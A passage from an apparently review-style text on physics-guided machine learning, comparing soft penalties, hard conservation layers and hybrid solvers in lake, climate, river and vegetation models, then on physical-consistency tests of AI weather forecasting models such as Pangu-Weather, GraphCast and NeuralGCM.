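Giving the network the physical model's estimate made it more accurate but hardly reduced the violations. On one October day in Mille Lacs, this network's predictions were close to all three measurements, but its predicted density fell with depth below 6 metres, where the measurements could not have revealed the mistake. On Mendota, the extra input and the penalty each reduced the error by 0.14 °C.

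A penalty's effect can easily be lost. Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, estimated the uncertainty of lake predictions with dropout, which switches off random parts of a trained network many times and measures the spread of the answers. In the answers for Lake Mendota, a network trained with a penalty violated the density rule at 34 per cent of neighbouring depths, compared with 32 per cent for an ordinary network. The penalty made no improvement even after the team averaged the answers.

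Karpatne and colleagues, by contrast, got a near-perfect result, and other work falls in between. *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) reported a violation rate for Mendota of 0.20 for an ordinary recurrent network, which processes the days in sequence, and 0.07 for one with physical guidance. A soft constraint can therefore work very well, but researchers have to check the finished model for violations.

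Daw and colleagues also built the correct density order into a network's design. The network predicts how much the density increases from one depth to the next, replaces any negative value with zero, and adds the result to the density above. A second learned part then converts density into temperature. The violation rate under dropout fell to 1 per cent. The remaining violations probably occurred because the conversion to temperature is learned, and most densities correspond to two temperatures, one on each side of 4 °C. The averaged predictions for Mendota were no more accurate than the ordinary network's, but the error at a small reservoir in Virginia fell from 2.27 to 1.88 °C.

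The penalty makes a prediction consistent with physical law but does not help explain why the network predicts 12 °C at 8 metres. The redesigned network is slightly easier to understand because one of its internal quantities is density, which a lake scientist can compare with measurements. It is still unclear how the network arrives at each increase in density.

### Energy budgets and practice on simulations

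A lake's heat content should change by the energy that enters minus the energy that leaves. In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Jia, Willard and colleagues penalised a recurrent network during training for breaking this rule. Their energy budget omits some minor processes, so they penalised only mismatches above 24 watts per square metre, the largest daily mismatch in the physical lake model.

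They also tried pretraining the network to imitate the physical model's simulations before training it on real measurements. The table gives typical errors for Mendota, in degrees Celsius.

| Measurements used for training | Physical model | Ordinary network | With energy penalty | With penalty and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (16 measurements) | 2.62 | 4.62 | 4.11 | 2.06 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.15 | 1.59 |
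| 20% | 2.32 | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 1.84 | 1.49 | 1.47 | 1.38 |

The energy penalty helped most when measurements were scarce. With all the data, it reduced the error by only 0.02 °C, much less than the variation between repeated runs. Pretraining helped more with every amount of data tested, even though the simulations came from a version of the physical model that was not calibrated to Mendota and had an error of 2.95 °C.

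The simulations did not have to resemble the lake closely. A network pretrained on simulations with Florida weather had an error of 9.11 °C on Mendota at first, but only 1.76 °C after learning from 2 per cent of the measurements. When the simulated lake was shaped like a martini glass, however, the error after learning from the same share of measurements was 2.22 °C, no better than without pretraining.

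*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) reports a test of the same combination of a penalty and pretraining on 68 lakes. The median error was 1.65 °C, compared with 1.78 °C for an ordinary deep network and 2.03 °C for a physical model. For two lakes studied in detail, the combination was the most accurate only when the simulations covered more varied conditions than the training measurements. Because the penalty was combined with pretraining, these results are not evidence that the penalty alone improves accuracy.

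Jia and colleagues warn that a stricter energy penalty could reduce accuracy by forcing the network to satisfy an incomplete equation. The same caution applies to any physical constraint. The rule that denser water lies below lighter water in a lake is very safe to enforce, but a simplified energy budget needs some tolerance.

### Rewarding agreement with a physical model

Sometimes there is no simple law to impose. Satellites measure the colour of the sea, from which researchers estimate the chlorophyll in the water, and the relationship depends on what else the water contains. Tuia and colleagues describe an approach for this problem called fair kernel learning. It comes from research on fairness, where the aim is to make a model's decisions independent of attributes such as a person's sex. For ocean colour, researchers can use the same mathematics in reverse and encourage the predictions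 to depend on those of an established physical model:

loss = prediction error + complexity − μ × dependence(prediction, physical model)

When μ is zero, this is an ordinary regression. As μ grows, the predictions follow the physical model more closely and may fit the measurements less well.

Dependence here means a statistical relationship, which can be curved, so the two sets of predictions don't have to be equal. If the physical model always estimates half the true chlorophyll, predictions twice as high can fit the measurements perfectly and still depend completely on the physical model. This means the method can tolerate some kinds of bias in the physical model.

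Rewarding agreement with a physical model is still a weaker requirement than a conservation law, because the physical model may be wrong. In the rainforest example, where learned estimates of photosynthesis exposed a fault in climate models, a strong reward for agreement could have hidden the discovery. The reward also does not show why the network and the physical model agree. However, if a researcher varies μ and accuracy falls sharply as agreement increases, the measurements and the physical model are in a conflict worth investigating.

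### A water budget in the last layer

Hard constraints work differently, and the water in a column of air is a simple example. Over some period, evaporation adds 3 millimetres to the column, winds bring in another 4, and the amount stored in the air rises by 1. The rest must fall as rain:

rain = evaporation + inflow − storage gain = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 millimetres

An ordinary network that predicts all four numbers separately might predict 5 millimetres of rain, leaving 1 millimetre of water unaccounted for. In a hard-constrained network, the learned part predicts only the first three numbers, and a fixed last layer calculates the rain. Training compares all four numbers with the true values, so an error in the predicted rain also changes how the network learns to predict evaporation, inflow and storage.

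The budget now closes for every input, but the predictions can still be wrong, because the errors only have to satisfy the same equation:

rain error = evaporation error + inflow error − storage error

If the true evaporation was 2 millimetres and the other two predictions were correct, the true rainfall was 5 millimetres. The network has overestimated both evaporation and rainfall by 1 millimetre, and checking the budget will not reveal either error. The budget can even close with an impossible value. With 1 millimetre of evaporation, no inflow and a storage loss of 2 millimetres, the layer would calculate −1 millimetre of rain. To prevent this, the designer could make the network predict a non-negative rainfall and calculate the storage change last.

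This kind of layer gives a limited explanation. Anyone can see that the network predicted 6 millimetres of rain because 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, but this arithmetic doesn't show what caused the rain. If the designer had chosen to calculate storage last, the same four numbers would seem to show that the air gained 1 millimetre because 6 millimetres of rain fell.

### Clouds in a climate four degrees warmer

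In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) compared soft and hard constraints on a much larger problem. Climate models cannot resolve individual clouds, so the team trained networks to imitate a detailed cloud model, using three months of a simulation of an ocean-covered planet. Each network took 304 numbers describing a column of air and predicted 218, mainly rates of heating and moistening at different heights.

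The predictions should satisfy four laws, namely conservation of energy, of water, of solar radiation and of the infrared radiation that the Earth emits. In the hard-constrained network, the learned part predicted 214 of the outputs and four fixed layers calculated the others. The soft-constrained networks minimised

α × violation + (1 − α) × prediction error

with α at either 0.01 or 0.5. The team then tested every network in the familiar climate and in one with a sea surface 4 °C warmer. Both the errors and the violations in the table are averages of squares, in W²/m⁴.

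| Model | Familiar climate: error | Familiar climate: violation | Warmer climate: error | Warmer climate: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 28 | 747 | 265 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Soft constraint, α = 0.01 | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Soft constraint, α = 0.5 | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Hard constraint | 169 | below 0.000000001 | 567 | about 0.000000002 |

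In the familiar climate, the unconstrained network was more accurate than the hard-constrained one and about as accurate as the one with the small penalty. In the warmer climate, the network with the small penalty was the most accurate, followed by the hard-constrained network and then the unconstrained one.

The square root of a violation is easier to interpret because it gives the typical imbalance in watts per square metre. For the unconstrained network, this was about 21 in the familiar climate and about 550 in the warmer one. The warming effect of added carbon dioxide is only a few watts per square metre. Imbalances in individual columns partly cancel out in a global average, but a small systematic remainder could still be as large as the effect climate modellers want to study.

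Beucler and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that constraints help networks generalise. The hard-constrained network obeyed the laws almost exactly in the warmer climate, but both soft-constrained networks predicted that climate more accurately. Every network's error also grew to at least 2.8 times its previous value. The comparison seems to include only one trained network of each kind, so repeating it could change some of the rankings.

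Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, training on 42 million samples from a year of simulation and tuning the networks more carefully. In the climate used for training, the errors were 149 for the unconstrained network, 151 for the soft constraint and 152 for the hard one. The hard constraint now reduced accuracy only slightly. But they cautioned that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training conditions, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate, citing another of their studies, *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2020).

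The likely reason is that four equations leave 214 of the 218 outputs unconstrained. A network can put the right total heat into a column but at the wrong height. In the larger experiment, the constraints improved predictions of a column's combined heating and moistening, but not of the separate parts.

When Beucler and colleagues calculated the heating and moistening at a particular height as remainders, the errors at that height increased. Someone studying the predicted profile might have looked for a physical reason, when the cause was the designer's choice of which outputs to calculate last. Giving these outputs about twice the weight in training reduced these errors but somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

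Adding the conservation layers after training usually gave worse results than training with them, because the network never learned from errors in the variables that the layers calculate as remainders. In one comparison, the error in a moistening rate calculated this way was 240 when the layers were added after training and 44 when they were present during training.

*Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) reports that a network running inside a climate model came close to conserving energy even without a built-in constraint. The network had been trained on simulations that conserved energy, so it could learn the relationship from examples. A simple correction made the conservation exact without noticeably changing the main results. The researchers could not test conservation of water in the same way because the network did not predict liquid water or ice.

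### Constraints on the whole atmosphere

Developers can also correct a global model's total energy after each time step. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) describes such a scheme for ACE, a network that imitates global climate models. An earlier version of ACE clearly failed to conserve energy when researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. The new scheme adds the same amount to the temperature everywhere, so that the atmosphere's total energy changes by the right amount. Other constraints keep rainfall from becoming negative and conserve dry air and water. The developers apply the energy correction only in the last phase of training, when the model already predicts the terms of the energy budget well.

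Such corrections matter much more for climate than for weather. Suppose a model adds 1 watt per square metre too much to the atmosphere. The air above each square metre has a mass of about 10,000 kilograms, so the extra energy warms it by about 0.002 °C in six hours. The error is less than 0.1 °C after ten days, but it would reach about 3 °C after a year if nothing offset it.

A global correction fixes the total without showing where the model went wrong. If a model loses heat over the tropical Pacific, adding the same amount of heat everywhere also warms Antarctica. The blog post *Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting* makes the related point that the modeller has to decide where to make the adjustment. The corrected forecast therefore satisfies the constraint globally, but the correction doesn't explain the weather in any one place.

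Hydrostatic balance is more local because it applies within each column. A network could predict the temperatures and the height of the lowest pressure level, and the layer-thickness formula could then give the other heights. The heights and temperatures would always agree, but a temperature error in one layer would shift the height of every level above it. An ordinary network can get the height right even when its temperature is slightly wrong, so enforcing the balance could make the height forecasts worse unless training also improved the temperatures.

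### Learned parts around a physical solver

NeuralGCM, the hybrid model from Google researchers, keeps the equations for the large-scale motion of the atmosphere and learns the rest. A forecast proceeds as follows:

1. A learned encoder converts the starting weather from the format of ERA5 into the solver's own grid.
2. The solver calculates how large-scale motion changes the wind, temperature and moisture.
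3. For each column of air, a neural network estimates the further changes due to processes that the solver leaves out, such as clouds, radiation and small-scale turbulence.
4. The model adds these changes together and moves forward by one time step.
5. After many steps, a learned decoder converts the result back into the format of ERA5.

The developers wrote the solver so that software can calculate derivatives through it, which let them run a forecast of several days, compare it with ERA5, and pass the error back through all the steps to adjust the network. Beucler and colleagues, by contrast, trained their cloud networks on one step at a time.

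Training through the solver helps the learned part produce accurate forecasts but makes it harder to interpret. If the solver's coarse grid weakens a jet stream, the network can learn to strengthen it again. Its output then combines real processes with corrections for the solver's errors, so a researcher cannot assume that the heating it predicts matches the heating that clouds and radiation produced that day.

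This design still lets researchers examine more than a single large network does. For any forecast, they can separate the effect of large-scale motion from the learned correction, or replace one part and run the forecast again. Climate modellers used a similar approach to trace the error in ocean heat transport to clouds. The network can add heat or water with no matching source, so the solver does not guarantee that the whole model obeys conservation laws. Only tests of the model's forecasts can show how closely it obeys them.

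### A vegetation model as a decoder

A different type of hybrid, used for retrieval, combines a learned encoder with PROSAIL, a model that calculates the light a canopy reflects. From satellite measurements, the encoder estimates leaf area, chlorophyll and PROSAIL's other inputs, each as a range of likely values. PROSAIL then calculates the spectrum that a canopy with these properties would reflect. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce the difference between this spectrum and the measured one, while PROSAIL stays fixed.

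An ordinary autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into numbers with no particular meaning, then reconstructs the input from them. Here each number has a name and a unit because PROSAIL uses it as a physical quantity, such as leaf area or chlorophyll content. An ecologist can therefore change the estimated leaf area, run PROSAIL again and see how the spectrum should respond. This gives a physical explanation of how such a canopy would produce the measurement.

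It does not explain why the encoder chose that canopy. The crop and the conifers in the earlier example have the same gap fraction, so a decoder based on the gap-fraction formula would reconstruct the measurement perfectly from either. The encoder's choice between them would depend on its training examples. A good reconstruction shows that an answer is possible, but a user still needs field measurements to find out whether it is right.

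The decoder also limits what the model can represent. PROSAIL describes a uniform canopy, so it cannot represent the gaps between crowns in an open forest. The encoder might compensate with an incorrect leaf area that happens to reproduce the spectrum. Because the value would still be labeled "leaf area", the error could be harder to notice than one in an unnamed feature.

### Rivers where conservation did not help

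The best evidence that physical constraints don't necessarily improve predictions comes from hydrology. Hydrologists often forecast streamflow with long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which keep internal numbers, called memory cells, that they update every day. An ordinary LSTM can predict more water flowing out than came in as rain. *MC-LSTM* (2021) introduced a version that cannot, because its cells hold quantities of water and the network learns what proportion to store, move between cells or release. Some cells collect losses such as evaporation, and their water never reaches the stream.

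The mass-conserving network was slightly less accurate overall than the ordinary one but better for the highest 2 per cent of flows. In later tests on extreme floods, however, the constraint reduced accuracy.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023), in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, tested a possible reason why enforcing conservation of mass might make a model's predictions worse. The hydrologist Keith Beven had suggested that rainfall and streamflow measurements contain errors, so a model that has to balance them will pass those errors into its predictions. Frame's team used two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree, so at least one must be biased. They compared both networks with a conventional hydrological model in 530 American river basins. The table gives median scores on a scale where 1 is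 perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

| Model | With Daymet rainfall | With NLDAS rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Conventional model | 0.65 | 0.67 |

With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM did better on a related score in 323 basins and the mass-conserving one in 208. With NLDAS, the mass-conserving network did better in 282 basins and the ordinary one in 249. Frame and colleagues conclude that mass conservation appears to harm overall skill but explains only a small part of the conventional model's disadvantage. The table supports the second point especially well, since with Daymet the conventional model scored 0.12 below the ordinary LSTM and the mass-conserving network only 0.01 below.

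These results show that the measurements a model has to balance can be incomplete. For example, groundwater can enter a basin from outside without being included in the data. Frame's team make clear that the results do not cast doubt on the conservation of mass in real rivers.

The constraint also treats errors in rainfall data unequally. If a dataset overestimates rain, as Daymet probably does in the eastern United States, the network can send the surplus to its loss cells, but it has no equivalent source of extra water if a dataset misses rain. The network formally conserves mass, but part of its budget consists of unmeasured losses, so its physical consistency is weak evidence that it evaporates the right amount of water.

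### Snow in a network's memory

Building in a conservation law might still make a river model easier to explain, even if it does not make the model more accurate. But ordinary LSTMs can also develop recognisable internal quantities. In *NeuralHydrology*, Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019) examined LSTMs with no built-in conservation law for two river basins, one with snow and one without. They found internal patterns that agreed with hydrologists' general understanding of how water moves through a basin.

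*MC-LSTM* reports similar behaviour in the mass-conserving version. The combined contents of four memory cells closely followed the amount of snow calculated by Snow-17, an established snow model. Because of the constraint, these cells contain a quantity of water. In an ordinary LSTM, a cell that rises and falls with the snow has no unit, so a hydrologist has to work out how its value relates to real snow.

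The match is encouraging but fairly easy to obtain. Snow builds up in winter and melts in spring, so many quantities with a yearly cycle will correlate with it. The four cells were also ones with a correlation of at least 0.8. The comparison was with Snow-17, which is itself a model, and not with measured snow.

A researcher could run a more demanding test by removing 10 millimetres of water from the supposed snow cells in March and checking whether the predicted streamflow fell by up to that amount during the spring melt. If the flow fell immediately, or hardly changed at all, the cells would probably not be acting as snow. The same test is possible in an ordinary LSTM, but nobody would know how large a change in the cell corresponds to 10 millimetres.

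In *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) take a simpler approach. They start with a single store of water that conserves mass, learn from data how water enters and leaves it, and add hydrological processes step by step. A hydrologist can examine each learned relationship separately and judge whether it makes sense. The model is readable mainly because it is small and its parts correspond to processes hydrologists already know, though conservation also helps by giving the store a clear meaning.

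## Checks of AI weather forecasts against physical laws

Researchers can check an AI weather model against physical laws by testing whether the wind, pressure, temperature and humidity in a finished forecast are consistent with one another. Many of the faults they have found come from blurring caused by how developers train the models.

### Why training on average errors blurs a forecast

Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 metres per second to one of three towns, each equally likely, and leave the other two calm. The table compares three forecasts by their average error, added up over the three towns.

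| Forecast for the three towns | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 0 and 0 | 533 | 26.7 |
| 6.7, 6.7 and 6.7 | 267 | 26.7 |
| 0, 0 and 0 | 400 | 20 |

On squared error, the best forecast is a weak wind everywhere. This holds in general, because

average squared error = variance of the outcome + (average outcome − forecast)²

and the forecast affects only the last term, which is zero when the forecast equals the average of the possible outcomes. On absolute error, the best forecast is the median, which is zero for each town, so the storm disappears altogether. The developers of Pangu-Weather, an early AI weather model from Huawei, trained it on absolute error. Only the first forecast describes weather that could happen, and no other forecast in the table does worse on either measure.

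Forecasts that average over possible outcomes become more blurred further ahead, because the number of possible outcomes grows. This blurring damages some physical relationships more than others. The geostrophic wind is proportional to the pressure gradient, so if each possible weather map is in geostrophic balance, their average is too. Kinetic energy, however, depends on the square of the wind speed. If a storm is equally likely to hit any of three towns, the averaged forecast shows a third of its wind speed over each town, and these weak winds together have only a third of the real storm's energy. A blurred forecast can therefore look well balanced while lacking much of the atmosphere's energy.

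### Early tests of Pangu-Weather

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather's forecasts with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physical model. Pangu-Weather works on a grid of about 28 kilometres, but its forecasts had too little energy at wavelengths shorter than roughly 500 to 700 kilometres. The difference was hard to see on an ordinary weather map, but it mattered more for small, intense systems such as Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm. Five and a half days ahead, Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 hectopascals and the physical model predicted 957, while the actual pressure was 944.

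The ageostrophic wind, the part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance, was also too weak. This part is small but important because it makes air converge and rise, which produces rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, it weakened even more than the balanced part did. Bonavita used conservation of mass to calculate vertical motion from the horizontal winds. Over the oceans, this motion was about 40 per cent weaker than in physical forecasts of the same nominal resolution. The wind and vertical-motion figures come from only a few days in September 2023, so their exact size is uncertain.

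Averaging over possible outcomes explains only some of this. ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, whose mean is close to what squared-error training aims to produce. After 12 to 24 hours, this mean still had nearly all the fine detail in ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it. By day five, the ensemble mean had lost energy in large weather systems, but Pangu-Weather had not. *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) describes a similar gap, in which an idealised cyclone blurred by typical position errors weakened more slowly than the cyclones in AI forecasts.

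### Nine measures of physical consistency

Kasteleyn and colleagues wanted a standard test that anyone could apply to any model. From a public archive, they took one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020 for five models: the learned models Pangu-Weather, FuXi and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, the hybrid NeuralGCM, and ECMWF's high-resolution physical model.

Three of their nine measures concern conservation. For dry air, they calculate

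dry air mass = sum over the globe of area × (surface pressure / g − water vapour per square metre)

drift = 100 × slope of dry air mass over time / dry air mass at the start

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the slope comes from a straight line fitted through the forecast. The drift is in per cent per day and should be close to zero. The atmosphere's total water and energy do change naturally, so for these the team subtracts ERA5's drift over the same days.

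Three more measures compare the energy of the forecast wind with ERA5's at each wavelength. The effective resolution is the wavelength at which the forecast's energy falls below half of ERA5's. The spectral residual measures the size of the mismatch over all wavelengths, and the spectral divergence measures whether the energy is distributed among them as it is in ERA5.

The last three test relationships between variables. The geostrophic wind follows from the geopotential Φ at latitude φ and longitude λ:

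eastward wind = −(1 / (f × a)) × ∂Φ/∂φ

northward wind = (1 / (f × a × cos φ)) × ∂Φ/∂λ

Here a is the Earth's radius and f is the strength of the Coriolis effect. The imbalance is the root mean square difference between this wind and the one in the forecast, and

excess geostrophic imbalance = imbalance in the forecast − imbalance in ERA5

The team treats hydrostatic balance the same way, using the formula for layer thickness. The ninth measure compares how quickly temperature falls with height, in the tropics and in the middle latitudes of each hemisphere.

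| Measure | Physical model | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift, % per day | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | – |
| Water drift, % per day | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | – |
| Energy drift, % per day | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.018 | −0.002 | – |
| Effective resolution at 12 hours, km | 112 | 315 | 269 | 320 | 334 |
| Effective resolution, km | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |
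| Spectral residual | 0.67 | 0.32 | 2.01 | 2.37 | 2.55 |
| Spectral divergence | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 2.85 | 5.06 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance, m/s | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.8 | +2.1 | +28.8 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance, m²/s² | −1.7 | −11.9 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −33.6 |
| Temperature profile mismatch | 0.0025 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.0052 | 0.0081 |

The values are for 240 hours except where the table gives 12 hours. The first three rows are empty for FuXi because the archive did not contain its humidity data.

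Even small energy drifts matter because the atmosphere holds about 2.6 billion joules above each square metre. Pangu-Weather's drift corresponds to a loss of about 5 watts per square metre relative to ERA5, enough to cool the air by roughly 0.4 °C in ten days. The physical model loses about 3 watts per square metre, less than Pangu-Weather but more than GraphCast. Kasteleyn and colleagues expected it to lose some energy, because weather centres tune such models for accuracy over several days rather than for closed budgets.

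NeuralGCM's near-perfect result for dry air is very weak evidence that the model conserves it. The archive lacked NeuralGCM's surface pressure, so the team used ERA5's instead. Water vapour makes up only about 0.25% of the atmosphere's mass, so the calculation mostly measured whether ERA5 conserves dry air. To justify the substitution, the team showed that it hardly changes the long-term result for the physical model, but that model already conserves dry air well, so the test can't show whether the substitution would hide a loss in another model. NeuralGCM's results for water and energy depend much less on surface pressure.

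The effective resolutions are the clearest evidence of blurring. GraphCast's went from 320 kilometres at 12 hours to 870 at five days and 1,127 at ten. NeuralGCM's stayed at 315, the finest wavelength its coarser grid can represent, so it started with less detail than Pangu-Weather but didn't lose any by this measure. The comparison depends on the cut-off, which here is half the energy. With a cut-off of 90 per cent, NeuralGCM's effective resolution at ten days is 2,502 kilometres, coarser than Pangu-Weather's 1,668. The team's sensitivity test also puts GraphCast at 1,251 kilometres with the original cut-off, so small differences between these figures don't mean much.

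FuXi's geostrophic imbalance exceeded ERA5's by 4.9 metres per second at 12 hours and by 28.8 at ten days. This could mean that its winds and pressures were almost unrelated, but it could also come from noise. FuXi's forecasts contained too much energy at the finest scales, which the team suspects is grid-point noise. If two points 28 kilometres apart have a spurious height difference of one metre, the geostrophic formula gives a false wind of 3.4 metres per second at 45 degrees latitude and almost 14 at 10 degrees. The fields are inconsistent either way, but smoothing the heights slightly might remove much of the problem.

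The same sensitivity may explain why Pangu-Weather has a positive excess here when Bonavita found its ageostrophic wind too weak. Bonavita excluded latitudes within 20 degrees of the equator, whereas Kasteleyn and colleagues excluded only those within 10 degrees. They also squared the differences, which gives more weight to large errors.

All five models were closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5. The team interprets this as a sign that the learned models' forecasts are unrealistically smooth and lack the small departures from balance found in real weather. That is plausible for GraphCast, which lost so much other detail. But the team also says that ERA5's hydrostatic imbalance comes mainly from interpolation between levels and from data assimilation. A forecast without those artifacts is not necessarily less realistic.

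Another weakness of ERA5 as a reference is that it contains less fine detail than ECMWF's physical model, so that model's poor spectral residual is partly due to its extra detail. When the reference is ECMWF's operational analyses instead, the physical model's residual falls from 0.67 to 0.15, and it overtakes the learned models on the temperature profile. The main result on blurring holds with either reference.

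Pangu-Weather and GraphCast date from 2022, so the results are better evidence about their style of training than about the models forecasters use today.

These measures also do not test whether a forecast is right. A program that ignored the current weather and replayed ERA5 for the same ten days of an earlier year would do almost perfectly on all nine, because its output would be a reconstruction of real weather. That output would be useless as a forecast, and its good scores would not show how the program produced it. Physical consistency was also only weakly related to accuracy within Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Across the days of 2020, none of the measures accounted for more than about 21 per cent of the variation in the usual error scores.

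### Storms, heatwaves and heavy rain

Global averages can also hide errors in the most damaging weather. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in November 2023. The AI models captured the storm's general structure, but their strongest winds differed from those in physics-based forecasts. The paper examines whether this is because the AI models do not reproduce the balance between wind and pressure. In 2026, Dacre and co-workers, including some of the same researchers, published a wider study of errors in the intensity of Northern Hemisphere midlatitude cyclones. Kasteleyn and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI models have trouble coupling wind and pressure in the way needed to represent a cyclone's intensity.

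*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such relationships on a much larger scale. The team compiled 820 events from 2022 to 2025 without looking at any forecasts: 314 periods of extreme heat, 106 of extreme cold, 275 of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones that reached land. Forecasting each event from different starting times gave 6,317 tasks. The team ran six AI models and compared them with GFS, the main American physical model. To score well, a forecast had to match ERA5 at the time of the event, which the replay program did not have to do.

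The team calculated 25 diagnostics, most of which combine several variables. Ten apply to every event, five to heat and cold, five to rain and five to tropical cyclones. For rain, separate diagnostics measure how much water vapour the air holds and how quickly the winds bring it together. For cyclones, the diagnostics cover features such as the circling wind and the warmth of the core. The team measures these features relative to each storm's centre, so a forecast can get the structure right even if it puts the storm in the wrong place.

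Each diagnostic gets a score:

score = 100 × exp(−(E / S)²)

E is the root mean square difference from ERA5, and S is a scale the team fixed in advance. For the geostrophic wind in heat, cold and rain events, S is 5.3 metres per second. An error of half S gives a score of 78, an error equal to S gives 37, and an error of twice S gives 2.

The team averages the scores over forecast lengths, then over diagnostics of the same process, then over processes, so a process with five diagnostics counts no more than one with a single diagnostic. An event's score gives equal weight to the general diagnostics and to those specific to that type of event. The overall score uses only the general ones. FengWu scored highest overall at 46.0, followed by Aurora (42.6), GraphCast (42.4), Pangu-Weather (42.1), SFNO (38.0), FourCastNet 3 (35.5) and GFS (26.8).

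| Type of event | Process | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | All seven processes | FengWu |
| Cold | Transport of heat and moisture, stability, fronts | FengWu |
| Cold | Hydrostatic structure | Aurora, narrowly |
| Rain | Amount of water vapour | GraphCast |
| Rain | Transport and convergence of moisture | FengWu |
| Tropical cyclones | Circulation near the centre | Aurora |
| Tropical cyclones | Warmth of the core | GraphCast |
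| Tropical cyclones | Outflow at the top | FengWu, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, almost equal |

These differences are more useful than the overall ranking. A developer who wants better rain forecasts from GraphCast would learn that it predicts water vapour relatively well, but that the way its winds gather the vapour needs more attention.

GFS's last place is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues compared every forecast with ERA5, and the AI models started from ERA5 while GFS started from its own analysis. Bonavita estimates that starting from ERA5 adds about six hours of forecast skill relative to ECMWF's operational forecasts, because ERA5 uses later observations. When Wang and colleagues compared GFS with its own analyses, its overall score rose to 30.3 and its tropical cyclone score rose by 8.6 points. They do not claim that AI models are generally better than physical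 ones.

The score probably also favours blurred forecasts. It compares maps point by point, except in tropical cyclones, where the team recentres each storm for the structural measures. A sharp front forecast slightly out of place therefore counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred. Many of the diagnostics are calculated from differences between neighbouring points, which amplifies sharp features further. FourCastNet 3, a newer model that keeps more fine detail, came last among the AI models, which is consistent with this bias.

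The diagnostics can reveal differences between models that ordinary error scores miss. For Cyclone Meari in August 2022, the team compared Pangu-Weather and GraphCast on height, temperature, humidity and two wind components, each at three levels. The two models' errors differed by at most 10 per cent in each of these 15 fields, but Pangu-Weather scored 38.76 for physical structure and GraphCast 29.25. In a heat event in August 2024, Aurora's errors were 26 per cent larger than FourCastNet 3's, but its physical structure score was almost 13 points higher.

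Wang and colleagues chose eight such cases because the gaps were large, so the cases don't show how common such gaps are. Meari's gap shrank to 3.71 points under one of the other scoring settings they tried. Across all the events, ranking the models by physical score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by ordinary error, with a correlation of 0.89. For tropical cyclones alone, the correlation was 0.70.

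Wang and colleagues' result does not necessarily conflict with the weak link that Kasteleyn and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. Kasteleyn's team mostly checked whether a forecast looks like a possible state of the atmosphere, while Wang's team checked whether it has the right structure in the right place at the right time, which is itself a kind of accuracy.

Neither test identifies the cause of a fault. A developer can use the scores for Meari to locate a fault in the storm's circulation or outflow, but a network could produce the same weak storm by responding too weakly to warm water, blurring the vortex or accumulating errors over many steps. Good scores are just as ambiguous. A network could predict a warm core because it has learned how condensation heats the air, or because storms of that size in its training data usually had one.

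### Small errors and the butterfly effect

Forecasts can also go wrong in how their errors grow. In the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance first grows very quickly in convective clouds and then spreads to larger scales. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it grows at first, so each further improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, although many people use the term for any sensitivity to small changes. If errors of every size instead doubled every two days, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would extend a forecast by about 20 days.

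In 2023, Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect by making tiny changes to its starting state. In ICON, a physical model, the smallest changes grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In Pangu-Weather, the changes grew slowly and at the same rate regardless of size. In 2026, Selz and Craig reported the same failure in models with quite different designs, including Aurora, GenCast and NeuralGCM.

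Newer models produce ensembles, and developers train many of them to get the range of outcomes right rather than the average, which greatly reduces blurring. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3, and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM. They compared 50 five-day forecasts from each with ECMWF's physical ensemble, all starting on 26 June 2021, when there was strong convection over North America. They measured the spread among the forecasts by adding the variances of the eastward and northward winds and separating the result by wavelength.

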